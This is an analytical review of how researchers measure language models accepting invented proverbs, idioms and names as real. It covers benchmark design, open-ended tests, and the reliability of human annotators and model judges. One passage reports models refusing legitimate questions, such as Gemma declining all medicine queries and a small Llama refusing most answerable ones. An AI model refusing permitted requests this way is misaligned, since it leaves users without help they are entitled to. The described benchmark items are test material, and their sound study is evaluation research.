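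Góral and colleagues also found that instructions can mask a model's ability to notice that no option is correct. They gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never objected, but it objected 99% of the time when the prompt warned that the correct answer might be missing. ProverbIT is less restrictive because it includes a "none" option, but it still asks models to complete a proverb, which "none" doesn't do.

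### A better design

A better version of ProverbIT would mix questions that include the true ending with questions that don't, to measure false rejection as well as false acceptance. Every question would have a "none" option and the same number of choices, in random order.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, did something close to this with questions about long passages of English. They removed the correct answer from two questions in every five and tested eleven models, with reasoning turned off or set low. In one format, every question had a "none of these" option. In the other, the model matched five questions to a shared list of answers, and only the instructions said that a question might have no answer. The results for three of the models, in percent, were:

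| Model | Answered when no answer was right: option / instructions | Said "none" when an answer was right: option / instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 / 17 | 18 / 20 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12 / 28 | 27 / 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55 / 92 | 9 / 2 |

Listing "none" as an option reduced one error but increased the other for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma. ProverbIT's main score would show only the improvement.

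Researchers should also limit the test to proverbs each model knows. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, did this with mathematics questions. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all three attempts, then removed the correct option and let the model abstain. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19% of the time. The wording of the instructions greatly affected the results. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 9% of the time when told to abstain if no choice was correct, but 33% when told to abstain if unsure. "Unsure" may not describe a model that has worked out the answer, even when that answer isn't listed.

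Before testing, Kim and Jung discarded 72 of 1,237 questions because another option could also have been correct, and 47 more because of errors in the answer key. Discarding them lowered GPT-5's error rate from 13.5% to 10.2%. The equivalent for ProverbIT would be to search a large Italian corpus for each synonym ending and drop any that people use.

None of these changes would show whether a model that picks a synonym accepts it as the real wording. Researchers could test this by asking the model which ending is closest for each proverb, then whether that ending is word for word what Italians say. A model making a best guess would choose the synonym and then answer "no". If it answered "yes", it would have accepted the invented version as real.

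## Open-ended questions about invented sayings

People who come across an unfamiliar saying usually ask what it means, and rarely ask whether it is real or choose its ending from a list. Asking what a phrase means implies that it has a meaning. The model can reply in any form, so researchers have to decide which replies count as accepting the phrase as real before they can calculate a false acceptance rate.

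### Four kinds of answer

Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots* illustrates how much replies can differ. The writer asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to define "I've got ketchup in my pocket and mustard up my sleeve", which she had made up while cooking dinner. The three answers and the badger overview are examples of four kinds of reply:

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
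| Rejection | Claude stated that the ketchup phrase was not an established English expression and declined to define it |
| Marked guess | Gemini stated that it was not a standard idiom, then read it as a joke on having an ace up your sleeve |
| Plain explanation | An AI Overview defined "You can't lick a badger twice" as if English speakers used it |
| Invented background | ChatGPT defined the ketchup phrase and claimed that it had caught on with Gen Z on social media |

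The clearest hallucination is invented background about a saying. ChatGPT's statement about Gen Z is a factual claim about English speakers, and it is false even if the definition is sensible.

A plain explanation is also a hallucination if it calls the invented phrase an idiom or a saying. An explanation that begins "This means that..." only implies that the phrase is an established saying, but someone who asks what a phrase means will usually take the answer as a report of how people use it, as they would a dictionary entry.

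People disagree about whether a model should guess at a meaning, even if it says it is guessing. Gemini made no false claim about the phrase, so it didn't endorse the phrase in Hosseini and colleagues' sense. Tom's Guide still criticised Gemini for not just calling the phrase nonsense. That seems too strict, because the user has already been warned and may want to know how other people would understand the words.

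False acceptance doesn't cover every error a model can make. A model can also reject a real saying, or support a correct rejection with made-up evidence.

### The AI Overviews episode

The April 2025 episode began when the author Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios asked Google what "peanut butter platform heels" meant and posted the result on Threads. According to Tangermann, the overview connected the phrase to an experiment that used peanut butter to show how diamonds form under high pressure. Greg Jenner then posted the badger answer on Bluesky, and journalists started trying their own phrases.

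On 23 April the software developer Simon Willison tried "A swan won't prevent a hurricane". The overview described it as a saying about events beyond anyone's control, with the swan as a symbol of something small and harmless. It also linked to two articles about "black swans", a term for rare and unexpected events. Willison pointed out that the links had nothing to do with the phrase and made the answer look more credible than it was.

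Some readings were less sensible. When Engadget tried "You can't golf without a fish", the overview suggested that the fish might be a golf ball, because of its shape. Tangermann's article includes two explanations of "the bicycle eats first", one about cyclists eating enough carbohydrates and the other about learning to balance before learning harder skills. If the phrase had an established meaning, the two answers would probably have agreed.

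Google replied on 24 April in a statement that Android Authority printed. It said that for nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the little content available, and sometimes also show an overview to provide context. Google called searches with little relevant material on the web "data voids" and said it had made changes to stop overviews from appearing for them.

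A year earlier, Google (2024) had described a related problem, in which an overview faithfully linked to one of the only websites that dealt with the user's question. That source was bad, but a newly invented saying has no source at all, so the overview's definition can't have come from a page about the phrase. Google's 2025 statement also described overviews as "backed up by top web results", which doesn't fit Willison's example.

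Hiding the overview prevents the false claim, but it also prevents the overview from offering a useful guess that is labeled as one. The episode doesn't show how often overviews explained invented sayings, because people mostly shared the funniest answers.

### Is it wrong to explain a new phrase?

A second article published the same day, Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025), partly defended the overviews. New expressions enter the language all the time, and people often mishear or misremember old ones, so a search engine can't easily tell a nonsense phrase from a new or garbled one. If it explained only expressions it could find, it wouldn't help users who had heard a real but recent one.

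The article also argued that the overviews were fairly good at working out what a speaker might have meant. Its main criticism was that users couldn't tell whether Google was citing someone else's answer or making a best guess. On this view, the badger reading was useful but poorly presented.

This argument is strong because it requires only something a model can do. Deciding whether anyone uses a phrase is hard, as the Slovene and Persian examples show, but adding "I can't find this as an established saying" is much easier. Google even had the relevant evidence. Android Authority noticed that the same results page showed no matches for the exact phrase.

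The defence works less well for some of the other answers. Labelling the peanut butter answer as a guess would not make it defensible, because it describes an experiment instead of interpreting the words. The two bicycle readings can't both be what a speaker meant. A user who has misheard a saying needs the real one, and may not discover it if the model fluently explains the wrong words.

Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, objects to this kind of evidence for a different reason. Sarkar developed the argument in 2024, before the badger episode, about answers such as Google's advice to eat a small rock every day. Sarkar argues that people who ask questions that lead to such answers already know the right answer and want something absurd to share, so in that sense the absurd answer is correct. Sarkar advises researchers not to use these exchanges to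 motivate improvements to AI systems.

The people who typed in the badger phrase weren't looking for a definition. But Sarkar allows that when the absurdity isn't obvious, an answer can mislead someone who really wants to know. This applies to many invented sayings. A learner of English has no easy way to tell that "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" isn't a proverb, whereas nearly everyone knows not to eat rocks. Invented phrases can also reasonably stand in for the misheard and badly translated ones that people sincerely ask about, provided that researchers choose the invented phrases in advance and count every answer.

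### False acceptance of invented names

NonExistentRefusal, the HalluLens task that inspired FFE-Hallu's test of fake idioms, uses invented names rather than invented sayings. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models about things that don't exist, using ten wordings such as "Can you describe the...?" They defined the false acceptance rate as the share of answers in which the model failed to abstain.

They invented names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing words from real names, then checked the results against databases. This gave 8,000 names, such as "Penapis lusitanica". For businesses, events and products, they had language models brainstorm names and then searched the web to make sure that none existed, which gave three sets of 650 names.

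Three models from different companies shared the brainstorming because the scores depended on which model made up the names. For example, Mistral Nemo did best on names it had made up itself. A similar effect could have influenced the FFE-Hallu scores, since GPT-4o drafted two of the four kinds of fake and the closely related GPT-4.1 had the best average.

The table gives results for six of the models, in percent. The last column comes from another HalluLens task, with questions based on Wikipedia that the models should have been able to answer.

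| Model | Mixed names accepted | Brainstormed names accepted | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 | 2.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61.0 | 20.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | 78.0 | 7.8 |

All 13 models accepted more of the mixed species names. These names are made of real parts and follow the naming rules, so little about them looks wrong.

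The small Llama model accepted few invented names, but it also refused five out of six questions that it should have been able to answer (last column). Gemma is a more extreme case because it refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented. Bang and colleagues therefore gave it a false acceptance rate of zero for medicines. Without that category, Gemma 2 27B's rate for mixed names would be 81% instead of 61%.

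Another Llama model classified each answer by whether it implied that the thing existed. Its labels matched those of human judges on about 95% of a sample of 440. Some answers are hard even for people to classify. For example, one Claude model's answer described the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering species from Mexico and added that this was all the model could confidently say.

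Bang and colleagues expect that in most cases a model should give no information about an invented thing. This works for an invented plant, since nothing true can be said about where it grows. But the words of an invented saying already mean something, and a model can interpret them without implying that anyone uses the phrase. For sayings, the question put to the judge is therefore a better rule than a ban on giving information. Under that rule, plain explanations and invented background would count as false acceptances, but guesses marked as such would not.

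### Scoring answers by degree

A yes-or-no rate counts the cautious answer about the Mexican plant the same as a page of invented botanical detail. Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation* describes a graded score that HZI researchers used to test 57 models on 200 fabricated species names. For each name, a model gets 3 points for refusing, 2 for describing its knowledge as limited, 1 for an intermediate claim and 0 for claiming extensive knowledge. The model's score is its average over all the names.

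The best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of at most 0.5% of the names, and the weakest did so for about 65%. Counting claims of limited knowledge as well raises the highest rate to about 92%. Much of a weak model's apparent error rate can therefore depend on how researchers treat its most cautious answers.

An average can hide important differences. A model that claimed limited knowledge of every name would score 2, and so would a model that refused two-thirds of the names and claimed extensive knowledge of the rest, although the second is much more likely to mislead someone. Publishing the share of answers at each level would show the difference.

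The scale also doesn't quite suit sayings. It rates how much knowledge an answer claims, and an answer marked as a guess claims no knowledge of the phrase, however long it is. Three paragraphs on what the ketchup phrase might suggest, following a statement that it isn't an idiom, would claim less than "It's an old saying". Researchers would do better to report how many answers were of each of the four kinds.

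### An experiment in Brazilian Portuguese

da Cruz (2026), in *Os LLMs compreendem expressões idiomáticas?*, put open-ended questions about idioms to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The 140 expressions were in four groups of 35: opaque idioms, whose words give little clue to the meaning; idioms that mention parts of the body; idioms tied to Brazilian culture; and fakes that da Cruz invented. He searched the web and dictionaries to check that the real idioms were in use and the fakes were not.

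Many of the fakes resemble real idioms. "Viajar no ketchup" ("to travel in the ketchup") differs by one noun from "viajar na maionese" ("to travel in the mayonnaise"), which Brazilians say of someone who is talking nonsense.

Claude saw each expression three times, in separate conversations with different prompts:

- The zero-shot prompt, which has no examples, simply asked what the expression meant in Brazilian Portuguese.
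- The few-shot prompt told Claude that it was a specialist in idioms and gave three worked examples. It then supplied the expression and a sentence containing it.
- The chain-of-thought prompt, which sets out steps for the model to follow, gave Claude the role of a linguist with a doctorate. Claude first had to establish, with evidence from text collections, whether the expression was a conventional idiom. If it wasn't, Claude had to stop there.

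Da Cruz scored the answers from 0 to 3 on whether Claude detected the idiom, explained its meaning accurately, described its use appropriately and recognised its cultural background. For the fakes, the important result is how many Claude rejected:

| Prompt | Fakes rejected | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 6 of 34 | 82% |
| Few-shot | 11 of 35 | 69% |
| Chain-of-thought | 22 of 24 | 8% |

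Claude accepted 28 of 34 fakes with the zero-shot prompt, which is the closest to what an ordinary user would type. In the Tom's Guide test, however, Claude was the only chatbot to reject the ketchup phrase outright. The two tests used different languages and probably different models. They also differed in difficulty, because a long, absurd sentence is easier to recognise as a joke than a real idiom with one word changed.

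The answers that accepted fake sayings included plain explanations and invented background. Claude explained "abotoar o paletó de graveto" ("to button the twig jacket") as an idiom for dying, with the jacket standing for a coffin. The real Brazilian idiom "to button the jacket" does mean to die, and the fake version only added the twigs. For "talk more than the spider woman", Claude made up a folk tradition in which the spider is talkative.

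The difference between the zero-shot and few-shot results could easily be due to chance (p = 0.265). The few-shot prompt also encouraged acceptance, because all three worked examples were real idioms with definitions and Claude was instructed to follow the same pattern for the next "idiomatic expression". Adding a fourth example, in which an invented expression is rejected, would have tested more fairly whether examples help.

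A storage error lost 11 of the 35 chain-of-thought answers, so the figure for that prompt is uncertain. If Claude had accepted the invented sayings in all 11, its false acceptance rate would have been 37%. Da Cruz calculated that this would still be significantly lower than the rate with the few-shot prompt (p = 0.016).

### Better recognition or more rejection

The 105 real idioms help show whether the chain-of-thought prompt made Claude better at telling real idioms from fakes or only made it reject more of both.

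With the few-shot prompt, Claude analysed all 105 idioms correctly. With the chain-of-thought prompt, da Cruz accepted its analyses of 29 out of 31 body-part idioms and 21 out of 29 cultural ones. The acceptance rate for opaque idioms was between these two. Claude therefore did worse with the stricter prompt, especially on cultural idioms, which foreigners are probably least able to work out for themselves.

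Claude succeeded on 50 of the 60 body-part and cultural idioms (83%). The ten failures may not all have been rejections. If they were, the average of the percentages of real idioms accepted and fakes rejected, which is how LexTALE scores its word test, would rise from 66% with the few-shot prompt to 88%. Even if Claude had accepted every fake whose answer was lost, the average would be 73%.

That improvement doesn't prove that Claude got better at recognising idioms, because the average can also rise when an overly accepting model becomes stricter. If its sensitivity (d′) had stayed at the few-shot level and only its cutoff had moved, until it accepted 8% of fakes, it would have accepted about 77% of real idioms. (The formula can't handle a perfect score, so this estimate counts half an error among the 105.) Claude actually accepted 83%, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the results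 are consistent with a model that became stricter but no better at telling real idioms from fakes.

Da Cruz similarly concludes that structured prompts change how readily a model accepts an expression but don't give it an effective way to test whether people use it. Claude couldn't consult the text collections named in the prompt, so the frequencies and examples it cited weren't real evidence. Even a correct rejection could therefore contain hallucinations that don't show up in the rejection count.

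A stricter prompt can still be useful, depending on how many of the sayings people ask about are fake. Suppose 5 in every 100 are. At the rates above, Claude would accept 3 or 4 of the fakes with the few-shot prompt and reject no real sayings. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it would accept almost no fakes but reject about 16 real sayings. That might suit an editor checking a manuscript for invented proverbs, but it would be a poor default for a search engine.

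### When every idiom is real

Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI as a Bilingual Dictionary*, found no hallucinations in a task that looks similar. They picked 100 English idioms at random from a dictionary project, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 for English and Chinese definitions and example sentences, and proofread all 200 entries.

This result doesn't conflict with the Brazilian one. Zheng and Chen tested only established idioms, so a model that explained every phrase as if it were real would not have been penalized. Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to doing this with the few-shot prompt, handling every real idiom correctly but accepting more than two-thirds of the fakes. The study of English idioms is good evidence that these two models rarely make up meanings for common idioms. It found no errors in 200 entries, so the true rate is probably below about 1.5%.

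The entries contained no hallucinations, but not all of them were sound. Gemini defined "broad in the beam" as having wide hips, but its example sentence used the phrase to describe a wide ship. Zheng and Chen attribute this mismatch to the model avoiding offensive descriptions of people. In a news corpus they checked, 10 of 13 examples of the phrase described people's bodies.

When Zheng and Chen asked Gemini for published examples of idioms with links to the articles, it sometimes gave plausible web addresses that didn't exist, although what it wrote about the idioms was accurate. It could often identify the mistake and supply a better link when they asked it to check one.

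## Who assigns the labels, and how reliably

For FFE-Hallu's production and translation tasks, Hosseini and colleagues had two native Persian speakers label every answer independently, and a third annotator settled disagreements. The researchers then had two language models label the answers to test whether models could replace human annotators.

### Agreement between native speakers

The two annotators gave the same label to between 83.5% and 96% of each model's answers. In the production task, they disagreed on 27 in every 200 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 17 in every 200 from GPT-4.1. Claude had only 11 fewer hallucinated answers than GPT-4.1, so the third annotator's decisions on these answers could have determined which model hallucinated less.

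Raw agreement looks better than it is when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would choose the same label if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

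Qwen3-235B's translations show the difference. The final labels were 94% hallucinated, 4.5% correct and 1.5% incorrect, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.045² + 0.015², or about 0.886. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would match 89% of the time. The annotators matched on 95.85%, which gives:

kappa = (0.9585 − 0.886) / (1 − 0.886) ≈ 0.64

Hosseini and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58. They calculated it from each annotator's own labels but have published only the final ones, which easily explains the small gap. Kappa would be 0.58 if each annotator had labeled nearly 95% of the translations as hallucinated.

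Careful annotators can still have a modest kappa when real sayings are rare. By the final count, only 12 of Qwen's 200 translations were real sayings, and the annotators disagreed on about 8 answers. They agreed on most of the invented sayings, but 96% agreement is weak evidence that they could reliably pick out the few real ones.

### Checking the reported figures

The same calculation works for every model. The table compares the reported kappas with ones recalculated from the final labels, using the dictionary definitions for the production task:

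| Model | Production: agreement | Kappa: reported / recalculated | Translation: agreement | Kappa: reported / recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.5% | 0.84 / 0.85 | 90.16% | 0.80 / 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.5% | 0.82 / 0.78 | 91.19% | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 0.78 / 0.81 | 92.23% | 0.87 / 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.5% | 0.72 / 0.74 | 88.08% | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| Gemma3-27B | 87.5% | 0.66 / 0.81 | 89.12% | 0.70 / 0.72 |
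| Qwen3-235B | 94% | 0.58 / 0.87 | 95.85% | 0.58 / 0.64 |

For translation, the two versions are close, which suggests that the method is sound. (The translation percentages all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 193, not 200, so seven answers per model seem to be missing from the comparison.)

For production, two kappas are far too low for the agreement reported with them. Qwen's should be about 0.87, not 0.58, and Gemma's about 0.81, not 0.66. Using the final labels can't explain Qwen's gap, because each annotator's labels can differ from them only on the 6% of answers in dispute. Even in the most extreme case, kappa would stay above 0.8. Claude's reported kappa of 0.82 is slightly too high, since 86.5% agreement on three labels can't produce a kappa above about 0.80.

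The reason for these discrepancies is unknown. Qwen's reported kappa is the same for both tasks, so someone may have copied it from one table to the other, but that wouldn't explain Gemma's. The percentages could also be wrong instead of the kappas. If Qwen's kappa is 0.58, the annotators agreed on only about 81% of its answers, and its labels would be noticeably less reliable.

The table barely supports the conclusion that Hosseini and colleagues draw from the percentages. They argue that annotators agree more about models that hallucinate heavily, because outright fabrications are easy to spot, and less about strong models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude, whose answers are more often borderline. Qwen fits this pattern, with the highest agreement on both tasks, but the other models don't. The annotators agreed least about DeepSeek-V3 on both tasks, although it hallucinated far more than GPT-4.1,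 which had the second-highest agreement in production.

### Two model judges

The model judges were GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search. Each had to return one label and a short reason. The table shows how often each judge matched the human labels, followed by kappa:

| Model judged | Production: GPT-4.1 | Production: Gemini | Translation: GPT-4.1 | Translation: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
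| GPT-4.1 | 70.5%, 0.41 | 75%, 0.58 | 76%, 0.41 | 79%, 0.53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.5%, 0.55 | 75.5%, 0.60 | 70%, 0.35 | 73%, 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5%, 0.39 | 70%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.42 | 66%, 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.5%, 0.45 | 67%, 0.51 | 58%, 0.32 | 67%, 0.46 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62%, 0.42 | 65%, 0.32 | 58%, 0.26 | 65%, 0.32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5%, 0.41 | 70%, 0.42 | 59%, 0.06 | 73%, 0.15 |

Neither judge came close to the agreement between the two native speakers. Gemini matched the human labels more often than GPT-4.1 did for every model and task. Its kappa was also higher, except on Gemma's production answers, where the reported figure is probably an error. The reported 65% agreement and kappa of 0.32 are identical to the figures for Gemma's translations. No human label covered more than 39.5% of the production answers, so chance agreement can't exceed 39.5%, and 65% agreement implies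 a kappa of at least 0.42.

Hosseini and colleagues also write that GPT-4.1 became a much less reliable judge as the answers got worse. This is true of translation, where its kappa fell from 0.41 on its own answers to 0.06 on Qwen's, but not of production, where its kappa was about the same for its own, Gemma's and Qwen's answers.

GPT-4.1's typical mistake as a judge was to label a non-existent saying as a real one with the wrong meaning. This moves answers from "hallucinated" to "incorrect" without changing the share labelled correct, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice. It also lowers the measured hallucination rate most for the models that invent the most sayings. If a judge misses 40% of hallucinations, a true rate of 90% is understated by 36 points and a true rate of 20% by 8.

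The annotators labelled 94% of Qwen's translations hallucinated, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 59% of the full set. Even if every agreement was on a hallucinated translation, GPT-4.1 gave another label to at least 35 of every 94 hallucinations. A judge that labelled every translation hallucinated would have agreed with the annotators on 94%.

The kappa narrows this down further. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement that the published figures imply:

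chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For GPT-4.1 judging Qwen, chance agreement is (0.59 − 0.06) / 0.94, or about 0.56. It also equals the sum, over the three labels, of the annotators' share times the judge's share. Since the annotators' shares are known, GPT-4.1 must have labelled about 59% of Qwen's translations as hallucinated, 35 percentage points below the annotators' share. For Gemini the figure is about 72%.

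People consistently labelled Qwen's answers hallucinated, but these figures show that GPT-4.1 did not. This contradicts Hosseini and colleagues' explanation for Qwen's low kappas, which is that people and judges both applied that label consistently.

### Different instructions for people and models

Some of the disagreement between the human annotators and the judges may come from their instructions. In the production task, the annotators count merely literal phrases as hallucinated, but the judges are prompted to label them incorrect. A judge that found a plain phrase such as "a conceited person" in ordinary use could reasonably follow its prompt and label the phrase incorrect, and Hosseini and colleagues would count that label as an error.

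This would produce the mistake they describe, a hallucinated answer labelled as incorrect. It can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt for translations has no such rule. Like the human scheme, that prompt assigns the label "hallucinated" to any expression that doesn't exist as an idiom, yet GPT-4.1 made the mistake especially often on translations.

The translation prompt has a different gap. It shows the judge only the English saying and the model's answer, whereas the production prompt includes the expected Persian idiom and its meaning. In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) found that such information can matter a great deal. They compared GPT-4o's ratings of how well sentences conveyed an idiom's meaning with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.78 when the prompt included the meaning and 0.11 when it didn't. For translated sentences, the figures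 were 0.67 and 0.45.

Other researchers have avoided the mismatch by giving people and models the same instructions. Ye and colleagues did this when checking whether pairs of idioms in different languages were equivalent. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers of Luxembourgish checked 500 sentences using the model judges' prompt. They agreed on 414, with a kappa of 0.66, so people can still disagree often when they follow the same instructions. For FFE-Hallu, relabelling the disputed production answers under a single rule for literal phrases would show how much of the disagreement remains without the mismatch.

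### GPT-4.1 as its own judge

GPT-4.1 both took the test and marked it, so it may have favoured its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested language models as judges on pairs of answers to questions with known solutions. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem.

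FFE-Hallu's judge prompts leave out the name of the model being judged, but this may not do much to keep a judge from favoring its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and that revealing which model wrote each answer hardly changed this.

Both studies had judges compare answers, whereas FFE-Hallu's judges label one answer at a time. The more specific risk there is that a model may learn the wrong wording of a proverb, produce it as an answer, and then find it familiar when acting as judge. A web search should correct this if the judge reads the results carefully.

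The published figures show no clear sign that GPT-4.1 favoured its own answers. It matched the human labels less often than Gemini did, but by about the same amount on its own answers (4.5 points in production and 3 in translation) as on Claude's (4 and 3). The calculation used for Qwen also shows that GPT-4.1 accepted far too many translations from both models, with no noticeable bias towards its own. It must have labelled between 85% and 90% of its own translations as correct, while the annotators accepted only 65%. For Claude's translations, the range is 78% to 89%, compared with the annotators' 60%.

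These ranges also show that GPT-4.1 approved some hallucinated sayings, which is a worse mistake than confusing "hallucinated" with "incorrect". The annotators labelled 10% of GPT-4.1's translations incorrect. Even if GPT-4.1 approved all of those, the hallucinated sayings it approved must make up at least another 10% of its translations. A user who relied on it to check a translation would have been told that these were real Persian sayings with the right meaning.

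### Correcting for a judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the rate it produces. Two figures are needed. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge labels hallucinated, and specificity is the share of all other answers that it labels as something else. The measured rate then combines the hallucinations the judge catches with its false alarms:

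measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 40% of a model's answers as hallucinated. The corrected rate is (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.65, or about 54%.

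Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for use in medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and points out that an uncorrected judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. The judge in the example would turn a true rate of 5% into 8%, making a good model look slightly worse than it is, and a true rate of 94% into 66%, making a bad model look much better.

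The correction requires people to label some answers to establish the judge's error rates. Suppose they label 100 hallucinated answers and 100 others, and the judge then labels 200 new ones. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected 54% a margin of error of about 13 points. Even if the judge labelled an unlimited number of new answers, the margin would only fall to about 8 points. If people labelled 200 answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be 7 points. So a judge this weak saves no work when the aim is to measure a single model.

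Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for many models could save work, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this is risky. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how much better the judge is than guessing. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, this value was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Dividing by a number that small greatly magnifies any error. In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, using the same error rates for two models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Fiedler found that another method, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them, performed better with weak judges.

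Readers can't apply the correction to FFE-Hallu from the published tables, because agreement and kappa don't separate missed hallucinations from false alarms. They would only need to know, for each model, how many answers received each combination of human and judge labels. Hosseini and colleagues have the labels to compute these counts.

### Model judges in other languages

Model judges also do poorly in languages other than Persian, although it is hard to say how poorly. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge the same answers in several languages (25 in all, across five sets of test items) and checked whether each model's verdicts stayed the same. The average kappa was only about 0.3, using the version for more than two labellers and treating each language as a labeller. Consistency was worst in languages with little training data. Larger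 models and models trained specifically on many languages were not reliably better.

That 0.3 makes the problem look worse than it is, for the same reason that Qwen's translations had a modest kappa. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, so a good judge would accept nearly all of them and chance agreement would be very high. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time on average. The comparison between languages is more informative than the average.

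FFE-Hallu is unusually careful compared with other work on such languages. It used judges from two companies, tested both on Persian and reported the poor results. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) surveyed 33 papers. Eight never checked their judges against people or known answers, including three that judged text in low-resource languages. Others checked them only in English, where judges' reliability is least in doubt. Fifteen of the 33 relied on a single family of models.

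A Vietnamese study suggests that the main difficulty is judging whether an expression exists, not figurative language itself. In *VIVID*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score explanations of 200 real idioms and proverbs from 0 to 5, and compared its scores with those of native speakers. Kappa was between 0.77 and 0.79 with all four prompts, well above anything the same model achieved in Persian. Every Vietnamese expression came from a dictionary, so GPT-4.1 never had to decide whether anyone used it. The languages and the scoring also differ, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much this matters.

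It would therefore make sense for native speakers, with a corpus to search, to decide whether each expression exists, and for a model to compare the meanings of those that do. The human work would shrink over time because whether an expression exists doesn't depend on which model produced it. Once annotators have established that nobody says "a mouse in a haystack" in Persian, a program can label it nonexistent whenever a later model produces it.
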